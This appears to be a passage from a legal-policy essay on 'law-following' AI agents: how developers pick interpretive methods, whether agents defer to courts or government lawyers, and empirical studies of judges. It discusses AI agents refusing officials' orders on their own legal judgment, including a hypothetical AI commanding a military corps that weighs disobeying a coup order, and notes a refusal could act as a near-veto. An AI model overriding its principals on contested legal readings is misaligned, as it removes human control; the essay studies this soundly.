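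The US Constitution contains even fewer instructions about how to read it. The Ninth Amendment forbids reading the Constitution's list of rights as a denial of other rights, and a few other clauses contain similar rules. Baude and Sachs find little else in writing. Congress has not tried to legislate a method for reading the Constitution, and Baude and Sachs think it is far from clear that Congress could. Judges therefore have to rely mostly on unwritten law, and people disagree about what it requires.

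Baude and Sachs (2019), in *Grounding Originalism*, argue that American legal practice requires a form of originalism. On their account, the legal system's official position is that Americans follow the law of the Founding and all lawful changes made since. If they are right, a developer has much less choice than Sunstein's view implies.

Other scholars dispute this. Vermeule, in *The Bourbons of Jurisprudence*, cites a paper by Emad Atiq and Jud Mathews, who criticise work like Baude and Sachs's for ruling out rival approaches by "unwarranted conceptual fiat". Vermeule is not neutral, because Baude and Sachs had just reviewed a book in which he defends a rival theory. But the dispute is still a problem for a developer, because training its agents to be originalists based on Baude and Sachs's argument means taking a side in a disagreement that no court or legislature has settled.

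Baude and Sachs can reply that the law may have an answer even when lawyers disagree about it. Lawyers also disagree about tax law, and some of them are wrong. But a tax court can correct a developer that gets a tax question wrong, while no federal court has the job of deciding in general whether textualism or purposivism is correct. A developer that chose the wrong method might therefore never find out.

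### Australia's statutory rule

Australia's Parliament has chosen a method for reading statutes and put it in a statute. *When Interpretation Acts Require Interpretation* (Duffy and O'Brien, 2017) traces how this happened. Around 1980, many legislators were frustrated with judges, especially on the High Court, the country's highest court, for reading tax statutes so literally that taxpayers could escape them. Lionel Murphy, a High Court judge, had warned that strict literalism would make income tax "optional for the rich". In 1981 Parliament added section 15AA to the Acts Interpretation Act, which sets general rules for reading federal statutes.

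Under the original section, courts had to prefer a reading that would promote a statute's purpose over one that would not. The section gave no guidance when two readings both promoted the purpose but one did so better. The High Court pointed this out in 1990, in a case on a similarly worded state law, and Parliament later changed the wording. Under the current section, as published in AustLII's *Acts Interpretation Act 1901*, courts must prefer the reading that "would best achieve the purpose or object of the Act" to every other reading, even if the statute does not state its purpose. The official compilation, the *Acts Interpretation Act 1901* (2024), also has a section on interpreting a statute with outside material, such as records of parliamentary debates.

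In 1990 the High Court held, again on a state equivalent, that judges may consider purpose from the start, even if the words do not seem ambiguous. A developer therefore cannot claim that an agent follows Australian federal law if the agent's method ignores purpose whenever the words look plain.

But one federal judge held that section 15AA applies only where the words leave two readings open, and that it does not let judges redraft legislation. Hearsay, an Australian legal journal, quotes the view that a statute's language is still "the surest guide to legislative intention", even though judges must also consider purpose. The developer still has to decide how far the agent's reading can depart from the words and still count as open.

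Someone also has to identify the purpose. If the benefits statute were Australian, section 15AA would require the agent to prefer the reading that best achieves the statute's purpose, but would not settle whether that purpose was to stop fraud quickly or to protect honest claimants from careless officials. Parliamentary records might help. If legislators wanted both and never discussed how to balance them, the agent would have to find the balance another way, and its training would influence the result.

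### Rules of interpretation also need interpreting

Critics can object that a rule about interpretation must itself be interpreted. If that takes another rule, that rule must be interpreted too. Baude and Sachs report a version of this regress objection from the constitutional scholar Richard Fallon, who argues that relying on legal canons only postpones the problem.

The interpretation statute of Queensland, Australia, also prefers the reading that best achieves a law's purpose. In 1994 the state's parliament added that this rule "does not create or extend criminal liability". Duffy and O'Brien explain that these words may only confirm that the rule does not create any crimes by itself, or they may forbid judges to rely on purpose whenever that would make more conduct criminal. They found that no Queensland court had decided between these two meanings in more than twenty years.

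Suppose an official in Queensland orders a law-following agent to do something that would be a crime if the agent reads the criminal statute according to its purpose, but not if it reads the words narrowly. The agent should consider the purpose and refuse if the added words only confirm the obvious, but it should treat the order as lawful, at least under that statute, if they forbid relying on purpose. A developer could follow Queensland's rules of interpretation carefully and still have to choose between these two readings of the added words.

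*What Makes a Method of Legal Interpretation Correct?*, a reply to Baude and Sachs in a UCLA law series, raises a related difficulty by separating the legal standards that govern interpretation from whatever ultimately makes a method correct. A legislature can enact a standard, but the standard alone cannot determine what it adds to the law, because that is also a question of interpretation.

Baude and Sachs accept that some uncertainty will always remain, because a closure rule applies only when the law is uncertain enough, and people can disagree about whether it is. They reply that rules of interpretation are still useful in the cases they settle. This seems right. Section 15AA needed interpreting, and its first version was badly worded, but it still ruled out the literalism that Parliament wanted to stop. The regress objection shows that rules of interpretation cannot eliminate the developer's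 discretion, but it does not show that they fail to reduce it.

### Treaties

Countries have also agreed on a method for reading treaties, set out in Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). Article 31 requires readers to interpret a treaty "in good faith", giving its terms their "ordinary meaning" in context and "in the light of its object and purpose". They must also consider later agreements between the parties about what the treaty means, and later practice that shows such an agreement. Article 32 lets readers use the negotiating record to confirm the treaty's meaning, or to determine it if Article 31 leaves it "ambiguous or obscure" or leads to a "manifestly absurd or unreasonable" result. Under Article 33, official versions in different languages normally have equal authority, and if they conflict in a way that Articles 31 and 32 cannot resolve, readers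 adopt the meaning that best reconciles them.

These articles leave less room for invention than a lawyer used to American debates might expect. For example, Miles argues in *Implied Terms in Treaties* that readers can add an implied term to a treaty only by interpreting its express terms under Articles 31 and 32, and that international law allows no separate process for doing so.

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) apply the idea of law-following AI to treaties. They propose that governments deploy agents that generally obey instructions but refuse any action that would breach a particular treaty. For instance, two rival countries might agree that their agents will never attack each other's power grids. Each country could then trust the other's promise more, because the other's agents would refuse an order to break it.

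Maas and Olasunkanmi consider two ways for such agents to interpret the treaty. The agents could apply the Vienna Convention's rules, or the countries could write special rules of interpretation into the treaty and set up a body to decide disputes. In both cases governments choose the method, so a company that built agents for both sides would have no authority to choose textualism just because it was easier to test.

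The company would still have some influence, because Article 31 lists ordinary meaning, context and purpose in a single sentence without ranking them. Suppose the treaty bans attacks on "power grids", and an official orders an agent to disable a factory's private generator. The ordinary meaning of "power grids" suggests that the order is allowed. But if the treaty's purpose is to protect civilians and the generator also supplies a hospital, that purpose suggests that the order is banned. Two agents could apply Article 31 in good faith and disagree. A dispute body could settle the question, but perhaps only after one of the agents had acted.

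### Whether hard cases have a best answer

For cases that the rules do not settle, the developer's defenders can also turn to Dworkin. He holds that the right reading is the one that fits the existing law and makes it the best it can be, so even a hard case generally has a best answer. If Dworkin is right, the developer must build an agent that finds that answer and is not free to choose a different one. Barzun, in *Constructing Originalism*, urges Baude and Sachs to embrace Dworkin.

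Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that judges and language models do similar work. Judges find patterns in past decisions and extend them to new cases, much as models find patterns in their training data and extend them to new prompts. When past decisions support several answers, a judge chooses between them by considering justice, policy or principle, and AI developers try to train models to do something comparable. In Constitutional AI, for example, a developer writes general principles and trains the model to apply them. Caputo compares this with Dworkin's theory, in which judges use principles to make sense of rules and past decisions.

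A law-following agent that used Dworkin's approach would have to look for those principles in the law, not take them from a company's list. Suppose the country's other benefits statutes always require officials to examine each person's case before stopping a payment. The principle that the state should judge claimants individually would then fit the law better than the principle that it should stop fraud as fast as possible. Those statutes, rather than the developer, would give the agent a reason to refuse the order to stop the town's benefits.

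But when both principles fit the law about equally well, the agent has to decide which is morally better, and its training will affect its answer. Caputo asks whose values should guide such decisions. Kolt and colleagues thought in 2026 that AI systems could not yet do this kind of moral reasoning effectively, although they expected progress. But greater skill would not remove the problem, because two equally capable agents from different companies might disagree about which principle was more just, and the legal materials alone could not show which of them was wrong. A judge in the same position has at least been publicly appointed, and a higher court can usually reverse the decision.

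Baude and Sachs suggest a more modest role for values. They discuss a sentence in which a committee denies a group a parade permit because "they advocated violence". "They" means the group, but if "advocated" is changed to "feared", it means the committee. Readers can't tell this from grammar, so they have to use what they know about committees and parades. Legal interpreters likewise need knowledge of the world, including what people value. But Baude and Sachs say that interpreters are mostly judging what norms other people hold, not what would be best.

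An agent could do the same. If a statute forbids "unreasonable delay" in paying benefits, the agent could look at what courts, officials and claimants have treated as unreasonable. That is partly a question of fact, and outsiders could check the agent's answer against the evidence. The developer's own values would have less influence than under Dworkin's approach, though this method would help less where the public is divided or has never considered the question.

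### Where the developer has least room

The developer has the least discretion where every recognised method of interpretation gives the same answer. In practically every country, this includes the central cases of serious crimes such as murder. The developer also has little discretion in fields with detailed rules for resolving doubt, such as contract law. Under American commercial law, for example, an agent that buys supplies for a ministry would assume a reasonable price if a contract did not state one.

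Treaties and Australian statutes leave the developer more to decide. The developer cannot choose the general method, but still affects how the agent identifies a purpose and weighs it against the words. Some American states are in a similar position. Baude and Sachs note that many states have written some of the canons into statute, and that New Mexico has enacted rules for interpreting its agencies' regulations.

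The developer has the most discretion in US federal law, especially where a statute uses broad words or the question is constitutional. This is awkward for O'Keefe and colleagues, who write mainly about the United States and particularly want government agents to obey the Constitution. Their defence works well for a president's order to kill a rival, but less well for an order that relies on a disputed theory of presidential power, because several methods of interpretation would have respectable support and the developer would have no written rule for choosing between them.

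The benefits order would therefore leave developers different amounts of discretion in different countries. An Australian developer would have to argue that its agent's response best achieved the statute's purpose, and a court could reject that argument under section 15AA. An American developer working for a federal agency could build a textualist or a purposivist agent and cite Supreme Court decisions in support of either.

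## The case for deferring to courts or to government lawyers

A developer might avoid choosing between textualism and purposivism by building an agent that adopts the legal conclusions of courts or government lawyers, who already interpret the law with public authority. Such an agent seems to need no method of its own, and anyone who objects to its reading of a statute can go to a judge or an official instead of the developer.

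### Predicting what a court would decide

No court has yet ruled on most disputed orders, so an agent built to follow the courts has to predict how they would rule. Under this prediction approach, it treats an act as illegal if a competent court would probably hold it illegal. The idea goes back to Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., then a Massachusetts judge, who wrote in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that a legal duty is "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make people suffer for doing or omitting certain things.

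Holmes told readers who wanted to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the consequences. O'Keefe and colleagues compare their AI henchman to this bad man, but they also consider prediction for law-following agents. A henchman would predict only whether its principal will get caught and punished, while a law-following agent would predict how a court would rule if it heard the case, and obey that ruling even if nobody was likely to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues add that following predicted rulings can be a sensible way to act under uncertainty even if Holmes was wrong about what law is.

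Supporters want an AI agent to predict how courts or government lawyers would interpret the law, mainly because an agent that relied on its own legal reasoning might reach radically unorthodox conclusions. Acting on those conclusions could threaten the stability of the legal order. An agent that relies on prediction follows the expected judgments of people who already have authority to settle legal disputes.

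In the benefits case, the agent would predict how the courts that hear claims against the agency would read "any payment it suspects to be fraudulent". If most of the judges are textualists, the agent gives the words great weight, whatever its developer thinks of textualism. Outsiders can also check the agent's predictions against later rulings, whereas no such test could show that purposivism is the right method. Deferring to courts therefore has an advantage over having the developer pick a method, because it replaces an argument about legal theory with a question of fact.

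O'Keefe and colleagues would not let the agent use certain facts, however, even if they would improve its predictions. It could not take into account that it could bribe or intimidate a judge, hide evidence, commit perjury or persuade the president to issue a pardon. Any of these might change the outcome of a case without making the act legal. O'Keefe and colleagues model this limit on the "Erie guess", named after a 1938 Supreme Court case. When a federal court has to apply a state's law and the state's own decisions are inconclusive, the federal judge estimates how the state's highest court would rule. In an example they borrow from Stephen Sachs, the judge could not properly base this guess on the fact that the state court's swing justice is easy to bribe.

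Bribery is easy to exclude, but suppose the agent predicts better when it knows which president appointed each judge. Some of the improvement may come from the judges' legal philosophies, which a lawyer making an Erie guess can reasonably consider. Some may come from loyalty to a party, which does not make an order legal. To admit the philosophies and exclude party loyalty, someone has to decide what counts as a legal reason. Predictive accuracy cannot settle that question, because the exclusion deliberately gives up some accuracy.

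### Which court, and at what date

The agent also needs to know whose ruling to predict. Suppose that in 2025 the president dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, and the White House then told an AI agent to close that commissioner's accounts. A statute let the president remove commissioners only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court had upheld that restriction for the same commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

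According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a federal district court ordered the reinstatement of Rebecca Slaughter, a dismissed commissioner. The appeals court refused the government's request to suspend that order, finding "no likelihood of success" in the face of a controlling precedent. The Supreme Court then suspended the order, and on 29 June 2026 it overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three.

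An agent that based its decision on how lower courts would rule would have refused to close the accounts, because those courts must follow a Supreme Court precedent until the Supreme Court overrules it. An agent that based its decision on how the Supreme Court would rule might well have complied, because the justices had been growing more sceptical of such restrictions since 2010. Both agents would have been predicting the ruling of a competent court, and both predictions might have been correct.

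An agent could always predict how the highest court would rule, because that court has the last word, but it would then disregard a precedent that every other federal judge still had to apply. It would also matter whether the agent predicted how the Supreme Court would rule if it decided that week or at the end of the case, perhaps after new justices had joined. The Court based its 2026 decision on the text, structure and history of the Constitution, so by its reasoning the restriction was already invalid when the president dismissed Slaughter. An agent that refused to help with the dismissal in 2025 would have followed the law as the lower courts stated it, but it would also have blocked an action that the Supreme Court later held lawful.

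The case also shows a drawback of always following existing precedent. The Court got the chance to reconsider *Humphrey's Executor* because a president acted against it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. Agents that never acted against a precedent would make such test cases rarer.

### How much each ruling counts

After picking a court and a date, the designer must still decide how much weight to give each precedent. A final Supreme Court decision on the same facts counts for a great deal, but much of the recent law on presidential power consists of weaker material.

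Interim orders are one example. In May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Supreme Court let the president keep members of two federal labour boards out of office while their lawsuits continued. Two months later, in *Trump v. Boyle*, it did the same for members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission and called *Wilcox* controlling. It said its interim orders are "not conclusive as to the merits" but "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases". Equitable discretion is a judge's power to decide who bears the risk of harm until the case ends. In *Wilcox* the Court had judged that letting a dismissed official stay in office risked more harm than keeping out one whom the president had wrongly dismissed.

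*Boyle* therefore applies to judges who receive a similar request, but it does not settle whether the dismissals were legal, which a law-following agent needs to know. The agent could ignore interim orders on that question or use them as evidence of how the justices will eventually rule. Judges and scholars disagreed about these orders. Justice Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, wrote that the majority had "all but overturned" *Humphrey's Executor* with hardly any explanation. Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the result but wanted the Court to hear the case at once, to avoid "extended uncertainty and confusion" about the precedent. In *169. Emergency Orders as Precedents*, Vladeck found a serious flaw in the logic of treating *Wilcox* as a precedent at all.

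The interim orders on dismissals were good evidence of the final outcome, since the president won the final decision in *Slaughter*. But in litigation over citizenship, the government won an interim ruling and then lost the final decision. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop recognising the citizenship of some children born in the United States to parents who were there unlawfully or temporarily. Three district courts found the order likely unlawful and barred officials from applying it to anyone. The Supreme Court, in *Trump v. CASA, Inc* (2025), held that such universal injunctions "likely exceed the equitable authority that Congress has given to federal courts". It limited them to what was needed to give complete relief to each plaintiff with a right to sue. A year later the Court held the order itself unconstitutional, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara*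 (2026) recounts.

An agent that only counted the government's interim victories would have been right about the dismissals and wrong about citizenship. A more careful agent would have noticed that *CASA* expressly left the legality of the citizenship order open, while *Wilcox* contained a hint about the merits. So the agent has to interpret interim orders, and its developer must decide how much weight it should give such hints.

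A court's judgment settles the dispute between the parties, and its opinion gives the reasons. The majority in *CASA* also rejected the view, which it attributed to Justice Jackson's dissent, that a district court's opinion has the legal force of a judgment and the executive must follow it everywhere. The majority suggested that if a judge in Alaska holds a criminal statute unconstitutional, the government can still prosecute someone under it in Maryland. A district court's opinion does not bind other judges in the same district.

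Suppose that, between the two decisions, an official told an agent to refuse a passport to a newborn whom no injunction protected. An agent that looked only at judgments would refuse the passport. An agent that predicted how a court would rule on the child's citizenship would give some weight to the three district courts and probably issue it. *CASA* does not decide between these designs, because it concerns what courts may order, and the majority accepted that the executive has a duty to follow the law regardless. A month after the decision, Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reported continuing confusion and disagreement about exactly what the Court had held.

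Regional appeals courts can also disagree with one another. Suppose the appeals court for the town's region has held a similar benefits order illegal, while two others have upheld such orders. If the agent follows the regional court, the town gets its money, but claimants elsewhere lose theirs under the same statute. If it follows the majority, it stops payments that the local courts would order the agency to make. If it follows its prediction of how the Supreme Court would rule, it may disagree with all three appeals courts. Following the regional court has the best support in ordinary legal practice, at least where claimants would sue close to home, but this is less helpful when people can sue the agency in several regions.

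### One judge and every agent

Giving a single ruling too much weight is most dangerous when many agents share a design, so O'Keefe and colleagues do not want one district judge to be able to redirect them all. They also expect pressure on the judiciary to grow as agents do more important work.

In *CASA*, the government complained that universal injunctions let plaintiffs choose a favourable court and win only once, while the government had to win everywhere. A developer that updated every agent after each district court ruling would recreate much of that problem in software, without any judge having ordered it.

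O'Keefe and colleagues point to the three-judge panels used in certain election cases as a model for their proposed panel of randomly chosen judges. Congress requires those panels because the cases need an unusual degree of public acceptance.

A panel of judges protects well against one judge's peculiar philosophy, but much less well where the profession is divided, as it is over textualism and purposivism. Suppose one judge in ten would accept some eccentric reading of a statute. Plaintiffs who can choose where to sue may find that judge, but if three randomly chosen judges vote independently, the chance that at least two accept the reading is under 3 per cent. If four judges in ten would accept it, the chance rises to about 35 per cent.

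A panel would also need a real dispute to decide, because federal courts generally cannot advise a developer on how its agents should read a statute before somebody faces a concrete injury. By the time a claimant in the town faced such an injury, the agent might already have stopped the payments.

Some legal limits on the executive never reach a court, and even a panel could not help with those. O'Keefe and colleagues regard this gap as perhaps the most important practical limitation of the prediction approach. Sometimes nobody has the right to sue, and sometimes the court lacks the power to act. In *CASA* the majority recalled *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which the Supreme Court concluded that James Madison, the secretary of state, had broken the law but that it had no jurisdiction to order him to comply.

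An agent could instead predict what a court would say if it could hear the case. But there would never be a ruling to check the prediction against, so outsiders would lose the test that made the approach attractive. The agent's answer would depend heavily on how it was trained to extend old cases to new questions.

### The government's own lawyers

Government lawyers answer many questions that courts never hear, and they could answer one about the town's benefits before Friday. The leading authority among them in the US federal government is the Department of Justice's Office of Legal Counsel. By statute, the attorney general advises the president and heads of departments on questions of law, and department regulations delegate much of this work to the office. According to *Office of Legal Counsel*, the department's description of the office's duties, it also reviews every proposed executive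 order for form and legality.

*Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*, an early 2025 article in Executive Functions, explains that the president has to interpret the law to carry it out, and that the president's interpretations bind the executive branch. Presidents usually delegate this to the attorney general, who by custom delegates it to the Office of Legal Counsel. Lawyers in other agencies effectively have to accept the office's conclusions.

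An agent that deferred to government lawyers would be in roughly the same position as a human civil servant. A benefits clerk does not normally overrule the Justice Department on what a statute means. Unlike an AI company's staff, the department's leaders are appointed by a president whom voters can remove. If the agency's lawyers approved the order to stop the town's benefits, the agent would comply, and the lawyers would be responsible for that interpretation of the law.

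However, the Executive Functions article observes that government lawyers use their own principles of interpretation, which favour presidential power, and that part of their job is to help the president achieve lawful goals. The office's guidance calls for its "best understanding of what the law requires", not simply an advocate's defence of a policy. But a developer can foresee that an agent that defers to the office will refuse fewer presidential orders than one that follows the courts.

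President Trump made the chain of authority explicit in Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025). Section 7 makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties" and bars employees from advancing a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States without permission. Trump does not appear to have revoked the order.

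It is unclear what section 7 means for an AI agent. The order takes its definition of "employees" from a statute about human civil servants, so it may bind the official who instructs the agent but not the agent itself. An agent that declines to stop a payment also may not have advanced any position on behalf of the United States.

The Democratic Party's national committees challenged section 7 because they feared it would end the independence of the Federal Election Commission, which regulates campaign money. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case in June 2025 (*Democratic National Committee v. Trump*) because the committees had not shown that anyone had applied the section to the commission or was about to. The judge did not decide whether the section was legal, so an agent trying to predict a court's view of it would have learned little from the case.

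The government's lawyers conceded to the judge that section 7 takes effect only through a formal legal opinion that indicates it is issued on behalf of the whole executive branch. A developer could build an agent that defers to such opinions but ignores an official's private assurance that the lawyers have approved something.

Deferring to the executive also requires a rule for when its members disagree. The Executive Functions article reports that the citizenship order contradicted an earlier opinion of the Office of Legal Counsel, and that several people had described the office as sidelined. The president prevails under the usual chain of authority, so an agent that deferred to the executive would have withheld papers from children whom the Supreme Court later held to be citizens. On the dismissal of Slaughter, however, the Supreme Court upheld the president's reading over that of the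 lower courts. Two cases cannot show which authority errs less often, but the citizenship case shows that an agent following the executive can be wrong about the Constitution for a year or more before a court corrects it.

### Whether refusal intrudes on the president's authority

An agent that refused to accept a president's interpretation might raise a constitutional problem. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law requiring the executive branch to use law-following agents would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law, but they leave the question open.

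In *Slaughter*, the Court held that executive power belongs to the president alone and that commissioners who wield it must be removable at will. This supports the argument that if Congress cannot protect a commissioner who defies the president, perhaps it also cannot require the president to rely on software that defies him.

The Congressional Research Service notes, however, that the Supreme Court has never questioned generally applicable procedural rules for how agencies do their work. Congress might present a requirement to use law-following AI agents as such a rule. An agent also doesn't need protection from dismissal to refuse a task, so the president can still switch it off and give the task to a person.

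That last reply holds only if there are enough people to do the work. If Congress barred every other kind of agent and the agency had already replaced most of its staff, the president would have nobody else to turn to. The agent's refusal would then be close to a veto, and its developer would have influenced when the agent used it.

### When the lawyers' opinion looks wrong

Deference is hardest to defend when the government's lawyers advise officials to disregard a statute. In April 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026) concluded that the 1978 law on preserving White House records exceeds Congress's powers and undermines the executive's independence. *OLC’s Attack on the Presidential Records Act is Not Worth a Fig Leaf* (2026), a Point of Order blog post, quotes the opinion's conclusion that the president therefore "need not further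 comply with its dictates" and describes a fairly muted reaction in Congress. A former Office of Legal Counsel lawyer pointed out in Lawfare that the Supreme Court had rejected President Nixon's challenge to an earlier statute on his own records.

Suppose that in mid-April an official told an agent to delete a batch of White House emails. An agent that deferred to the office would have deleted them, while one that relied on its prediction of how courts would rule would probably have refused because of the Nixon decision. The Standing, a publication that catalogues what it regards as abuses of power, reports in *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026) that in May a court ordered several White House offices to comply with the Act. The order did not directly bind the president or vice president, and it could not have restored emails that an agent had permanently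 erased in April.

Davidson (2026) describes a much more extreme case in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*. General Rennick commands an army corps of autonomous vehicles, drones and robots through an AI that can direct all of them without human help. Rennick tells the AI that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government, then orders it to send the corps to Washington, secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon, jam Congress's communications and disperse protesters.

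In a second version of the story, Rennick supports the order with a memorandum from the Office of Legal Counsel. It concludes that the deployment would be lawful under the Insurrection Act, which allows the president to use troops inside the country in some circumstances. The memorandum comes through verified channels, so the AI has no reason to think it is forged. But the AI finds the legal reasoning unsound and has no other evidence that anyone has invoked the Act. The AI does not know that the newly appointed head of the office is an associate of Rennick's.

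Davidson points out that if the AI defers, it risks helping with a military coup that the Supreme Court may regard as illegal. Courts can review domestic deployments, as in the litigation over President Trump's use of the National Guard, but a ruling might come too late to undo a successful coup. If the AI refuses, it puts its own legal judgment above that of a body with legitimate authority over the question. Its judgment might also be wrong, in which case refusing could leave the capital undefended during a real insurrection.

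The memorandum gives Rennick only limited support. The office has authority over questions of law, but whether the president has invoked the Insurrection Act is a question of fact. The AI could accept every legal conclusion in the memorandum and still refuse to act until the president confirmed invoking the Act. The memorandum covers the deployment, but nothing in the story suggests that it also covers jamming Congress's communications.

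The case is harder if the president has signed the order too. The AI's only remaining objection to the deployment is that the lawyers reasoned badly, and someone has to decide how bad their reasoning must be before the AI may disregard it. If any error is enough, the AI is following its own reading of the law, but if no error is enough, whoever controls the office can make the AI obey almost anything. A developer that sets the threshold between these extremes decides how much protection the country has against corrupt lawyers and how often its AI will overrule honest ones.

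Human officers face a similar problem. Ghiotto argues in *(Un)lawful Orders* that a legal justification gives a president's order a "gloss of lawfulness" that military officers find hard to overcome. Most of them are not lawyers, the test of manifest illegality is vague, and they face serious legal and professional consequences if they are wrong. An AI has no career to lose and may know far more law than a colonel, so it may be better at recognising a bad legal memorandum. But when one colonel misjudges an order, other officers can still judge it differently, whereas a single AI controls the whole corps in Davidson's story, so its misjudgement would affect the entire corps.

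### Choosing whom to obey

The choice between courts and government lawyers is the subject of an old constitutional dispute. Under judicial supremacy, the courts' interpretation of the Constitution binds the other branches, even outside the case that produced it. The Supreme Court took this view in *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), when it called the federal judiciary "supreme in the exposition of the law of the Constitution". Departmentalists hold instead that the president and Congress may interpret the Constitution for themselves. Many of them accept that the president must obey a court's judgment in a particular case, but not that the president must adopt the court's reasoning elsewhere.

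If ordered to delete White House emails, an agent built on judicial supremacy would follow the Nixon decision and refuse, while an agent built on departmentalism could follow the Office of Legal Counsel until a court issued a judgment that covered the emails. The developer cannot settle the dispute between the theories by citing *Cooper v. Aaron* or Executive Order 14215. Departmentalists deny that the Supreme Court has the final say about its own authority, and supporters of judicial supremacy deny that a president can displace the courts' reading of the law.

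The theories often overlap in practice. In *CASA*, the government's lawyer told the justices that the government would respect both the Supreme Court's judgments and its opinions, which is more than a strict departmentalist would concede. Both theories allow an agent to obey a binding judgment against the agency it works for. The disagreement matters most when government lawyers depart from a Supreme Court precedent or when lower courts have ruled in other people's cases.

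No court has ruled on the order to stop the town's benefits, and even supporters of judicial supremacy accept that the executive has to read a statute before a court does. The developer could therefore have its agent ask the agency's lawyers for a formal opinion on Thursday and follow it until a court ruled otherwise, without taking a side on judicial supremacy. The lawyers would decide how to read "any payment it suspects to be fraudulent", and the developer would need a rule only for when the opinion looked plainly wrong or didn't arrive by Friday.

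## How often the method changes the answer: evidence from courts and one contested order

Supporters and critics of the relocation objection disagree partly about facts. If textualists and purposivists nearly always reach the same result, a developer gains little power by choosing between their methods. If they often reach different results, and one method usually helps one political party, choosing a method is a political act even if the developer does it for technical reasons.

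Scholars have tested both points on American judges, but they cannot make a judge decide the same case twice, once as a textualist and once as a purposivist. Instead, they read published opinions, record which tools the judge cited, label each result liberal or conservative, and look for patterns. A judge may cite a dictionary because it led to the result or because it helps defend a result the judge wanted anyway, and the published opinion can look the same in both cases.

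### Judges' tools and judges' politics

Workplace law suits this kind of research because results are fairly easy to label. A ruling for the employee usually counts as liberal and one for the employer as conservative. In *Canons of Construction and the Elusive Quest for Neutral Reasoning*, Brudney and Ditslear (2005) examined more than 600 Supreme Court workplace cases spanning 34 years. They tracked ten interpretive resources, including the canons, and tested how reliance on each was related to the political direction of the result. They concluded that it is seriously doubtful whether canons can serve as consistent or impartial guides to a statute's meaning. They also found a group of cases in which the Rehnquist Court used canons to help defeat what Congress had demonstrably wanted.

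One reason may be that both sides can use the same tool. *Dueling Canons* (Krishnakumar 2016) examines cases in which the majority and the dissent relied on the same kind of argument to reach opposite results, as if one judge in the park case cited a dictionary to keep the truck out and another cited one to let it in. The justices fought extensively over the meaning of the text, and at far lower rates over purpose, intent or legislative history (the record of a bill's passage, such as committee reports), although textualists have long complained that purpose and legislative history are too easy to manipulate. They fought over dictionaries and language canons about as often as over the purposivists' favourite tools. Precedent produced more of these duels than most canons did, which counts against a developer's hope that following earlier decisions will avoid the problem.

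A recent study by Brudney and Lawrence Baum covers 660 Supreme Court decisions on labour and employment from 1969 to 2024. Over that period the Court moved far towards textualism. The share of majority opinions citing dictionary definitions rose from 1.0 per cent in the 1969–1976 terms to 30.6 per cent in the 2014–2023 terms. The share referring to legislative history fell from 48.5 to 13.9 per cent, and the share referring to purpose fell from 84.5 to 45.8 per cent. Krishnakumar reviewed the study for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

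Brudney and Baum found that, since 1986, both liberal and conservative justices reached results that matched their politics more often when their opinions used ordinary meaning than when they did not. This is the opposite of what we would expect if attention to ordinary meaning restrained judges. Before 1986, justices who cited legislative history, especially conservatives, were substantially more likely to reach results that went against their politics, but among conservatives this pattern later reversed. The reversal suggests that the political effect of legislative history depends heavily on who uses it.

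Some critics go further and argue that textualism itself favours conservatives. An essay published by the American Constitution Society (2019), a progressive lawyers' group, cites six empirical studies, four of them about Justice Scalia's opinions, and says that textual arguments almost always take textualists in the same direction. But most prominent American textualists have been conservatives, so a study of their opinions cannot easily separate the effect of the method from that of their politics. Brudney and Baum's finding about liberal justices suggests that the politics matter more. If so, a developer that picks textualism does not automatically help conservatives, because the result depends on the agent's own leanings.

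*Reconsidering Substantive Canons*, a study of 296 Roberts Court cases, also offers some evidence against the most cynical view of judges. It concludes that much of the conventional criticism of canons such as lenity is wrong or overstated. That criticism includes the charge that these canons let judges draw different meanings from the same text.

### Where judges and lawyers agree

The Supreme Court decides very few cases, and judges on lower courts seem less divided by method than its justices. Abbe Gluck, a law professor, and Richard Posner, a former judge, interviewed 42 federal appeals judges about how they read statutes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Do Judges Think of Chevron?* quotes their findings at length. None of the 42 was an extreme textualist or an extreme purposivist. All of them used legislative history, but none called purpose more important than the text, and those who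 cared most about purpose said they would not use it to go beyond what the words allow.

Gluck and Posner found no significant difference between judges appointed by presidents of different parties. The judges differed more by age, by whether they had worked in Congress, and by whether they sat on the appeals court in Washington, D.C. Younger judges relied more on rules and canons, while older ones spoke more openly about filling gaps in statutes as a legislator might.

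The sample was small, and The Volokh Conspiracy reports doubts about how representative it was. Posner's views were well known, so some judges may have adjusted their answers to suit him. Judges may also be mistaken in interviews about how they decide cases. But Czarnezki and Ford, in *The Phantom Philosophy?*, reached a compatible result from written opinions. They measured judges' interpretive philosophies by the tools the judges cited, then tested whether judges with similar philosophies agreed more often about cases. Neither philosophy nor political ideology significantly predicted agreement, but time spent together on the bench did.

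Judges can also disagree about method but agree about the result. In *Barrett v. United States*, a case about punishing one offence under two provisions, all nine justices supported Justice Jackson's conclusion, but five conservatives rejected part of her method. They joined all of her opinion except three paragraphs about what Congress had discussed, according to Balls & Strikes, a website that comments on courts.

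The best evidence that words restrain judges is an experiment in Martínez's *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025). He collected 180 real disputes in which a judge claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text and preferred one canon or similar tool to a rival that supported the opposite reading. He showed the disputed words and the facts to 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people and asked whether the words covered the facts. On average, 75 to 80 per cent of them gave the same answer. They should have split about evenly if canons simply cancel out, as some critics claim.

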